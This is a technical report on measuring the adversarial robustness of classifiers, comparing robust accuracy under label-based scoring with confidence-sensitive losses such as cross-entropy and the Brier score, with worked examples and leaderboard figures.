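# Adversarial robustness scored by correct labels and by confidence-sensitive losses

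## Classifiers, perturbations and worst-case scores

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, or computer files into safe and malicious. Its adversarial robustness is how well it performs when someone slightly alters the input to spoil the output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a change too small to see could make a neural network misclassify an image, often with high confidence. Researchers have since continued to develop attacks on classifiers and defences against them.

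Most adversarial robustness evaluations count correct labels. A classifier passes on an input if it still gives the right class after the worst change the attacker can make. A confidence-sensitive loss instead uses the probability the classifier assigns to the right class, and counts any fall in that probability as damage, even if the label stays correct.

### From input to label

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as horse, ship and frog. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier $f$ turns that list into $K$ numbers called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each class. A logit can be any real number, and only the differences between logits matter in what follows.

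The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

For three classes with logits of 3.11, 0.41 and 0, the exponentials are about 22.4, 1.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 24.9, gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The last step is argmax, which picks the class with the largest number. Exponentiating preserves order, so argmax picks the same class from the logits as from the probabilities.

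Argmax keeps only the class with the largest logit and discards the classifier's confidence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) studies the effect of multiplying every logit by the same positive number. This preserves the order of the classes, and therefore every label, but changes the probabilities. Halving the three logits above lowers the top probability from 0.90 to 0.68. Two classifiers can therefore assign the same label to every image while differing in every probability.

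Softmax guarantees that a classifier's outputs are positive and sum to one, but not that they are calibrated probabilities. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so of the predictions a classifier makes with confidence 0.8, 80 in 100 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a 110-layer network was, on average, substantially more confident than it was accurate.

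### What the attacker may change

An attacker who could replace the whole picture would always succeed, so any statement about robustness needs a limit. Write $\delta$ for the change the attacker adds to the input $x$. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest size $\delta$ may have, measured in a stated norm. The most common choice is the max norm, $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single number in $x$. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, measures the length of the change. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a claim of robustness is incomplete without the norm and the radius $\epsilon$.

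The budget that comes up most often is 8/255 in the max norm. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 then lets each value move by at most eight of the original steps. Suppose one pixel in a photograph of a horse has a red value of 120. The attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, may do the same to its green and blue values, and may do so to every other pixel in the picture at once, choosing up or down separately for each of the 3,072 numbers. (Some papers, among them *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), leave the values on the 0 to 255 scale and would write this budget as 8. It is the same budget.)

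Eight steps are about 3% of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. At the other extreme, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each value by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey, which defeats every classifier.

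That 3% is far more than an attack needs to fool an ordinary network. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results for a network with no special training against attacks. The network labels 91.67% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 39.15% under attack with a budget of 1/255, 6.46% with 2/255 and none with 8/255. The paper also reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been tampered with. They did badly at 1/255 but caught over 80% of the altered images at 8/255. They had just seen examples and knew what to look for, so the result doesn't mean that a casual viewer would notice the changes, but "imperceptible" is too strong a word for the standard budget.

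A change to an image can be noticeable without changing what the image shows. In *RobustBench*, the standard public leaderboard for robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, on the assumption that the true class should stay the same for every change within the budget. That assumption is slightly wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people and estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the images. The study was small, and its attacks targeted an unusually robust network. If an attacked picture of a horse really doesn't look like a horse any more, a classifier that becomes less sure of "horse" is behaving well, but either score may mark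 it down.

### One formula for both scores

Let $y$ be the true class and let $\ell$ be any loss, meaning a number that says how bad an output is when the truth is $y$. The worst-case risk of the classifier $f$ is

$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

For each image, the formula takes the largest loss that any change within the budget can produce. It then averages these losses over all images, which is what $\mathbb{E}$ denotes. The attacker chooses a new $\delta$ for each image, after seeing both the image and the classifier. Mądry and colleagues made this formula central to the field, though they trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

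One choice for the loss in the formula is the label error, which is 1 if the classifier assigns the wrong class and 0 if it assigns the right one, with a tie for first place counting as wrong. The maximum over $\delta$ is then 1 if any allowed change produces a wrong label, and the average is the share of images on which the attacker can succeed. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this average. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 45.8% in a strong attack they ran with the 8/255 budget.

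The other choice is a loss that depends on the probabilities. Write the truth as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, known as the one-hot target; with three classes and the first one true, it is (1, 0, 0). Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class and the logarithm is natural. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability vector and the one-hot target:

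$$\text{Brier} = (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k^2$$

Both losses are zero only when the classifier assigns probability 1 to the true class. In the example below, both are strictly convex in the predicted probabilities, meaning here that each further equal fall in $p_y$ adds more to the loss than the last. Replacing $\ell$ with either loss in the formula gives robust loss.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write out both versions, which differ only in the loss. Like most of the field, they treat label error as the real target and cross-entropy as a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that gradient methods can optimise. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) takes the same view of the two-class case. Cross-entropy can also be the target in its own right.

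Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the label version is NP-hard (no known efficient method solves every case) even for networks with one layer. An attack searches for a harmful $\delta$ but may miss the worst one, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a lower bound on robust loss. A certificate is a proof covering every allowed $\delta$, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an upper bound on robust loss.

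### An attack that leaves the label alone

In a small example, there are three classes and the first is the true one. On the clean image, the classifier outputs (0.90, 0.06, 0.04). The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and the output becomes (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).

| | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) |
| Label | class 1 (right) | class 1 (right) |
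| Label error | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.916 |
| Brier score | 0.015 | 0.545 |

The attack raises the cross-entropy from $-\log 0.90 \approx 0.105$ to $-\log 0.40 \approx 0.916$, and the Brier score from $0.10^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.04^2 \approx 0.015$ to $0.60^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.545$. The label error doesn't change. A classifier that gave each class a probability of one third would have a cross-entropy of 1.099 and a Brier score of 0.667, so the attack moves both scores most of the way to those of a uniform guess.

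Whether an attack has succeeded depends on how the classifier's output is used. If a perturbation sharply lowers the probability assigned to the correct label but leaves that label ranked first, it seriously harms someone who acts on the probabilities without affecting someone who acts only on the label.

Which perturbation is worst depends on the loss, and maximizing a probability loss can miss a perturbation that makes the label wrong. Suppose the budget also allows a second change, which takes the output to (0.48, 0.50, 0.02). The label is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.734 and the Brier score 0.521, both lower than for the first attack, because the true class keeps more of its probability. If these two changes were the attacker's only options, the second would give the worst-case label error and the first the worst-case cross-entropy, so an attacker maximizing cross-entropy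 would leave the label correct. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a similar example in a one-layer network with three classes, where the input with the highest surrogate loss has a label error of zero.

### Three things called confidence

In the example, the attack made the classifier "less confident", but that phrase has three possible meanings, and papers differ on which one they use.

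Guo and colleagues use "confidence" for the probability of the top class, whichever class that is. This is the usual meaning, and this report uses it from here on. Confidence equals the true-class probability, $p_y$, whenever the predicted label is right, so in the example both fall from 0.90 to 0.40. When the label is wrong, the two can be far apart, as with an output of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which has a confidence of 0.90 and a true-class probability of 0.05. Attacks can produce confident errors like this. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, a network got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%, so confidence alone would have given little sign of a problem.

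The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. With logits as the scores, it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, so in the example it drops from $\log(0.90/0.06) = 2.71$ to $\log(0.40/0.35) = 0.13$. The margin is positive exactly when the predicted label is right, whereas neither probability alone always shows whether it is. The margin's size is harder to interpret, because halving all the logits halves the margin without changing any label. A margin of 2 in one classifier may therefore mean less than a margin of 1 in another.

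In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) show that the predicted label must be right when $p_y$ is above 1/2, since no other class can have as much probability, and wrong when $p_y$ is below $1/K$, since some other class must have more. Between these bounds, it depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. With three classes, this range runs from 0.33 to 0.50 and includes the attacked output's $p_y$ of 0.40: (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) gives the right label and (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) the wrong one, though both have a cross-entropy of 0.916. With two classes, the range shrinks to the single point 1/2, where the classes tie, so $p_y$ determines whether the label is right in every other case. With ten classes, the range runs from 0.10 to 0.50.

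Computing $p_y$ or the margin requires the true label, which a researcher with a test set has but a user of the classifier generally doesn't. Corbière and colleagues wanted to use $p_y$ as a warning signal in deployment, so they had to train a second network to estimate it. For the attacked image, the user can directly see the predicted label, "class 1", and its confidence, 0.40.

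## Scoring by whether the label is correct

The usual way to score the attacked output above ignores the 0.40 and checks only that class 1 still came first.

### The zero-one loss

Label error is better known as the zero-one loss. Write $s_k$ for the score of class $k$, which may be a logit or a probability. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, define the loss as

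$$\ell_{01}(y, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_y \le \max_{k \ne y} s_k \\ 0 & \text{if } s_y > \max_{k \ne y} s_k \end{cases}$$

The "$\le$" counts a tie as an error. Papers differ on this, and Robey and colleagues count an input as an adversarial example only if a wrong class scores strictly higher than the correct one, so a tie passes. Real networks almost never produce exact ties, but the convention matters for a degenerate network that gives every class the same score on every input. Its robust accuracy would be 100% if ties passed and 0% if they failed.

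If probability moves gradually from class 1 to class 2 in the earlier clean output, (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), the loss stays at 0 until the two classes reach 0.48 each. It then jumps to 1 and stays there however confident the wrong prediction becomes. Because the slope of the loss is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it is undefined, gradient methods need a surrogate loss.

### Three meanings of a wrong label

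The formula compares the classifier's label with $y$, the true class of the original input. Some papers compare it with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three. The label of a perturbed input may count as wrong because it differs from

- the true label of the original input,
- the label the classifier gave the original input, or
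- the label a perfect labeller would give the perturbed input.

All three agree if the classifier was right about the original and no allowed change alters what the input shows. Otherwise they can disagree. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. The first two rows below use that image. The third uses a 3 that still looks like a 3 after the attack, but that the classifier had misclassified even before it.

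| Perturbed image | Classifier's label, before and after | Differs from original true label | Differs from clean prediction | Differs from perfect labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now a 5 | 3, then 3 | no | no | yes |
| Now a 5 | 3, then 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Still a 3 | 8, then 8 | yes | no | yes |

*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) counts an input as an error if the classifier gets it wrong to begin with, or if any change within the budget alters the predicted label. Equivalently, an input is an error if any allowed change gives a label other than the correct label $y$. Robust error is therefore clean error plus the share of inputs that are classified correctly but whose predicted label the attacker can change.

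The third definition can give a very different answer, as the formulas that Diochnos and colleagues derive for strings of random bits show. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when two particular bits are both 1, while a learned rule answers "yes" only when those two and 18 others are all 1. Changing the rule's answer takes about ten flips on average, so the rule looks robust by the second definition. But setting the two bits to 1 takes at most two flips and makes the correct answer "yes", while the rule still answers "no" on almost every string.

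Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem with images. They took a digit classifier that was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.4 of its range. They then altered images within that limit so that people read them as a different digit. The classifier's label matched people's on 60% of the images altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than guessing. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed only that the classifier would keep the original label, which was wrong for the altered images. A limit of 0.4 is very large, and the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests a much smaller problem for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

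Diochnos and colleagues and *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) both prefer the third definition, partly because a perfect classifier can have errors under the first. For example, if an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, the first definition counts the correct answer "5" as an error. But the first definition needs only the label that came with the test image, whereas the third needs someone to label every altered image an attack might produce. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the first as the most widely used, and benchmarks use it.

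Choosing a better norm for the budget can't fully close the gap. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### How the label became the standard

Some of the early work took confidence into account. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for hardly perceptible changes that made a network misclassify an image in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade a deployed classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence. *Wild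 Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, described attacks that maximize the classifier's confidence in a wrong class within the budget.

*DeepFool* (2015) used a looser condition, seeking the smallest change that alters the label, however narrow the new label's lead. This is the condition that lasted. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also required only that the top-scoring class be wrong when it defined an adversarial example. The condition is practical because nobody needs to decide how much confidence is "high".

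Even with a shared definition, results were hard to compare because researchers tested their own defences with attacks they had set up themselves. Stronger attacks later broke many of those defences. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user, and ran it on more than 50 published models. Nearly all were less robust than their papers had reported. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

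AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and drops an image as soon as one of them produces a wrong label. This saves computing time without changing the count of correct labels, but it does not measure how far the true class's probability could have fallen.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers based on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues, who founded it, accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. In their experience, defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. Randomness also makes the definition ambiguous, because "the label stays correct" has no single meaning if a classifier's label for one image varies from run to run.

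Researchers who submit a model must have a public paper and normally hand over the trained network so that the maintainers can repeat the evaluation. The leaderboard lists the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack, and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced. It also lists the network design, the place of publication and whether training used extra data, but not loss, confidence or calibration. A warning appears if AutoAttack's only gradient-free attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished, since that suggests the gradients were misleading.

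These are some of the entries that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, with a max-norm budget of 8/255:

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with an added filtering step | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 79 | Network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
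| 92 | Small network trained for provable robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| 99 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The runner-up does better than the leader under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the runner-up's filtering step lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, and the ranking uses the lower figure. A better attack could also lower the leader's 73.71%. The true robust accuracy of the network in 92nd place is known to within 0.4 percentage points, because a proof covers 32.24% of the test images and attacks have broken all but 32.64%.

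On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the leading model in RobustBench had a best known robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a Swin-L network ranked first on ImageNet in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 ranking in July 2026, the newest of which dated from 2024.

### Distance and certified radius

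A single perturbation budget is a crude test because an image whose label changes at 8.1/255 and one whose label survives up to 30/255 both pass at 8/255. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, call accuracy under AutoAttack the "gold standard" but criticise it for covering only one perturbation size.

An older measure avoids this problem. For each image, find the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the label wrong:

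$$d(x, y) = \min\big\{\|\delta\| : \ell_{01}(y, f(x+\delta)) = 1\big\}$$

DeepFool was an early method for estimating such a distance, though it measured the distance to a change in the predicted label. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x, y) > \epsilon$, so knowing $d(x, y)$ for every image gives robust accuracy at every budget.

The certified radius is a radius within which a proof guarantees that the predicted label can't change. For a correctly classified image, it is therefore a lower bound on $d(x, y)$. The proof may use the classifier's probabilities, but the guarantee covers only the label.

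Both measures are more detailed than robust accuracy at one budget, but they depend only on where the label changes. Two classifiers that give the same label to every possible input have the same distances, and any radius proved for one also holds for the other, even if one is nearly certain everywhere and the other barely prefers its top class.

### The case for counting labels

The most direct argument for label scoring is that many systems act only on the label. If a mail server deletes every message its filter labels as spam, a spammer gains nothing by lowering the filter's confidence from 99% to 60%, because the message gets through only if the label changes.

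Many other systems do use the probabilities. Some rank cases by score for human review, and others refuse to answer when confidence is low. Croce and colleagues used a confidence threshold to pick out images that belonged to none of the classes a network had learned. An attacker who lowers the confidence on a genuine photograph could make such a system reject it without changing its label. A defender of label scoring can reply that the evaluator should then count wrong decisions, including wrongful rejections. I think this works for a single system with a known threshold, but the people who run a public leaderboard can't know the thresholds of everyone who might use a model.

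Robust accuracy is also easy to understand. A score of 73.71% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images means that for 7,371 of them, no attack so far has produced a wrong label. A robust cross-entropy of 0.9 has no similarly simple interpretation.

But a count of errors measures harm only if every error does the same harm, and picking the most probable class is the best decision only under the same condition. Suppose that letting a malicious file through costs nine times as much as blocking a safe one, and that the scanner gives probability $p$ to "malicious". Letting the file through has an expected cost of $9p$ and blocking it costs $1 - p$, so the scanner should block whenever $p$ is above 0.1. If an attacker raises $p$ for a safe file from 0.02 to 0.30, the zero-one loss stays at 0, although the scanner now blocks the file. If an attacker lowers $p$ for a malicious file from 0.99 to 0.30, the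 zero-one loss rises to 1, although the scanner still blocks it. Label scoring can therefore understate the damage or overstate it. (An evaluator who knows the costs can again count wrong decisions instead.)

Label scoring also allows comparisons between very different models. RobustBench includes single networks of many designs as well as ensembles. Their logits have no common scale, but a correct label means the same thing for all of them. Label scoring would even work for a classifier that output only a label.

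Zero-one loss ignores how far the correct class leads the others. With three classes, outputs of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) both have a loss of 0 if the first class is correct. If 0.34 is the lowest confidence an attacker can force within the budget, the label is safe there, but that is enough only if the budget is the right one. A slightly larger change may be all the attacker needs to succeed, and real attackers have no reason to stop at 8/255. Measuring the distance to the nearest wrong label would show how much larger the change must be, but it would not help someone who has to act on the model's 0.34 confidence.

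Finally, rescaling a model's logits can't improve its true robust accuracy, because it doesn't change any predicted label. This makes it harder to climb a leaderboard without making the model more robust. Rescaling can still inflate measured robust accuracy, however. Croce and Hein showed that extreme rescaling can make gradients vanish, which can cause a weak attack to miss perturbed inputs that the model mislabels.

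Scoring only by whether the label is correct also hides poorly scaled probabilities. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained to resist max-norm attacks were underconfident on ordinary images. Their confidence and accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, and the ranking doesn't reflect this. Arguably it shouldn't, because a network's owner can rescale its logits after training, and a score that penalized such an easily corrected fault would mislead. When Croce and colleagues tried rescaling, it removed much of the difference between robust and ordinary networks, but not all of it.

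## Scoring by a strictly convex loss on the true label

A loss computed from the probabilities penalizes the underconfidence that Croce and colleagues found in robust networks. It also penalizes damage that no rescaling can undo, such as when an attack lowers the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.40 on one image and leaves other images alone. The size of the increase in each case depends on the shape of the loss.

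### Strict convexity

A loss $\ell$ is strictly convex if its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points. For any two different predictions $p$ and $q$ and any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\ell(\lambda p + (1-\lambda)q) < \lambda\,\ell(p) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(q)$$

Under a convex loss that is not strictly convex, the loss of a mixture of two predictions can equal the same mixture of their losses. Such a loss still rises with every step straight away from the one-hot target if its only minimum is there. A prediction partway from any other prediction $p$ to the target is a mixture of the two, so its loss is at most the same mixture of $\ell(p)$ and the minimum, which is less than $\ell(p)$. Moving straight away from the target lowers $p_y$ and keeps the wrong classes in the same proportions, as when (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) becomes (0.80, 0.12, 0.08).

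Cross-entropy depends only on $p_y$, so every fall in $p_y$ raises the loss. The Brier score also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability, and for a given $p_y$ it is lowest when they share it equally. It can therefore fall even when $p_y$ falls. If the first class is the true one, the score is 0.521 for (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) but 0.437 for (0.46, 0.27, 0.27), because the more even split outweighs the small fall in $p_y$. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so every fall in $p_y$ raises the Brier score too.

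The Brier score is strictly convex in the whole probability vector. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in $p_y$, with second derivative $1/p_y^2$, but it doesn't change when the other probabilities change and $p_y$ stays fixed. Suppose the first of three classes is the true label. The predictions (0.40, 0.60, 0), (0.40, 0, 0.60) and their midpoint (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) all have a cross-entropy of 0.916, although only the midpoint gives the right label. Their Brier scores are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.54.

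Statisticians disagree about whether a score should depend on how probability is spread over the wrong classes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, quote Bernardo's view that only the probability near the true value should count, and call it debatable.

Because cross-entropy is strictly convex in $p_y$, a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.118 to the loss, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.693. Cross-entropy has no upper limit (it is 6.9 at $p_y = 0.001$), whereas the Brier score never exceeds 2. Since attacks on ordinary networks often produce very confident errors, the robust cross-entropy of such a network may mostly reflect how extreme its worst errors are.

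### The linear loss

The linear loss, $1 - p_y$, also has its only minimum at the one-hot target and also rises whenever $p_y$ falls, but always at the same rate. It equals the probability of a wrong label when a classifier draws its label at random from its own probabilities. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, call this the 0-1 loss, as the natural extension of label error to classifiers that output probabilities. Its worst-case version is the chance of a wrong label when the attacker has to choose the perturbation before the draw. The attack that took (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) raises that chance from 10% to 60%, though argmax gives the right label both times.

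To see what the loss's curvature adds, suppose attacks on two images can force one classifier's true-class probability down to 0.5 on both, and another's down to 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other.

| Lowest true-class probabilities | Mean linear loss | Mean cross-entropy | Mean Brier score (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.82 |

The linear loss is the same for both classifiers because it depends only on the average of $p_y$. A strictly convex loss of $p_y$ is higher for the uneven pair, because the average of its values at two different points exceeds its value at their average. Cross-entropy and the Brier score therefore penalize one near-certain error more than two coin flips. The ranking by number of label errors is sensitive to small changes in probability. With two classes, 0.5 is a tie and counts as an error, so the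 first classifier has two errors and the second has one. If the first classifier's probabilities were 0.51, it would have none.

### When the loss settles the label

Corbière and colleagues showed that the predicted label is always right when the true class has probability above 1/2 and always wrong when that probability is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Since cross-entropy is $-\log$ of this probability, the label is right when the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and wrong when it is above $\log K$.

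The Brier score has similar limits, 1/2 and $1 - 1/K$, but they take a little more work. Write $t$ for $p_y$. If the label is wrong, some other class has probability at least $t$, so the Brier score is at least

$$(1-t)^2 + t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A Brier score below 1/2 therefore means a right label. If the label is right, every other $p_k$ is below $t$, so $p_k^2 \le t\,p_k$. Those squares add up to at most $t(1-t)$, and the Brier score is at most

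$$(1-t)^2 + t(1-t) = 1 - t$$

A right label also needs $t$ above $1/K$, so a Brier score above $1 - 1/K$ means a wrong one.

Ahmadian (2026) proves in *Minimal Superior Penalties* that none of the four limits can be improved. The losses of wrong predictions get arbitrarily close to the lower limit as the predictions approach an even split between the true class and one other. The losses of right predictions get arbitrarily close to the upper limit as the predictions approach uniform.

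| Classes | Cross-entropy: right below | Cross-entropy: wrong above | Brier: right below | Brier: wrong above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.5 | 0.999 |

Between the limits, the loss doesn't determine whether the predicted label is right, and a wrong prediction can have a lower loss than a right one. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) compares two predictions for an input whose true class is the second of three. The prediction (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) is right, with a cross-entropy of 1.079 and a Brier score of 0.653. The prediction (0.51, 0.49, 0) is wrong, but its cross-entropy is 0.713 and its Brier score is 0.520. Ahmadian et al. regard this as a defect and propose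 an extra penalty for wrong labels.

It is a defect for someone who acts on the label, but someone who acts on the probability of the true class does better with 0.49 than with 0.34. The correct prediction is also so close to uniform that a slightly larger perturbation would probably make it wrong.

Every image on which an attacker can force a wrong label has a worst-case cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, so if the robust cross-entropy is $R$, such images make up at most a share $R/\log 2$ of the total. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) proved this bound in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*. A robust cross-entropy of 0.2 therefore guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 71%. By the same reasoning, it guarantees that an attacker can force a wrong class to 90% probability or more on at most a share $0.2/\log 10$ of the images, or about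 9%. For the Brier score, the share of images with a forced error is at most twice the robust loss.

These bounds require the true robust loss or an upper bound on it, so they guarantee nothing when computed from the loss that an attack finds. Once $R$ reaches 0.693, the bound on errors is 100% and therefore uninformative.

With two classes, the limits are equal, so the loss on an image determines whether the classifier labels it correctly. The average loss over many images still doesn't determine how many are labeled correctly, so the two scores can rank two-class classifiers in opposite orders.

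### Two classes: an average over decision thresholds

The threshold of 0.1 for the file scanner described earlier came from its owner's costs, and other owners have different costs. We can scale these costs so that blocking a safe file costs $c$ and letting a malicious one through costs $1-c$. If the scanner gives probability $p$ to "malicious", the expected cost is $c(1-p)$ for blocking the file and $(1-c)p$ for letting it through. Blocking has the lower expected cost exactly when $p > c$, so the best threshold is $c$, which is 0.1 for the earlier scanner.

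Now take a file that really is malicious. An owner with threshold $c$ pays nothing if $p > c$ and pays $1-c$ otherwise. An evaluator who doesn't know the owners' thresholds can add up the costs over all of them, giving threshold $c$ a weight $w(c)$:

$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

With a constant weight of 4, the integral is $2(1-p)^2$, which is the two-class Brier score. With the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, the factor $1-c$ cancels, leaving

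$$\int_p^1 \frac{dc}{c} = -\log p$$

which is the cross-entropy. For a safe file, the owner pays $c$ whenever $p > c$, and the same two weights give $2p^2$ and $-\log(1-p)$. Both losses are thus totals of the costs that bad decisions impose on owners with every possible threshold.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the formula to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and its interpretation as a sum over decision problems to Schervish in 1989. Papers differ on the constant. Many, including *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), define the two-class Brier score as $(1-p)^2$, half the value used here, which makes the weight 2. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) accordingly equates half of that score with the plain average. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which is inconsistent with the costs they use but doesn't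 change any ranking.

Label error puts all the weight on one threshold, $c = 1/2$. Both kinds of error cost 1/2 there, and doubling that cost gives the zero-one loss, as *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) notes. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds that a loss with a single threshold can't distinguish two forecasts on the same side of it. Suppose an attacker lowers the probability of "malicious" from 0.90 to 0.60 for a malicious file. Nothing changes for an owner with a threshold of 1/2, but an owner who finds a false alarm three times as costly as a miss has a threshold of 0.75 and now lets the file through, as does every other owner with a threshold between 0.60 and 0.90. Their weighted costs add up to the rise in cross-entropy, $\log(0.90/0.60) \approx 0.405$.

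Flores and colleagues argue that false positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm in practice. But in their survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common metric for two-class classifiers at two of the three.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas cross-entropy gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of 0.5. Cross-entropy therefore emphasises owners for whom one kind of error is far worse than the other. The choice between them can matter because such scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

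Both losses also include thresholds that no real owner would choose. Assel and colleagues raised this objection in medicine, where doctors may consider only thresholds between, say, 5% and 20%. Flores and colleagues answered it by averaging over only the plausible range. An evaluator of attacked classifiers could do the same, but would have to justify the chosen range.

### Why one perturbation can be worst for everyone

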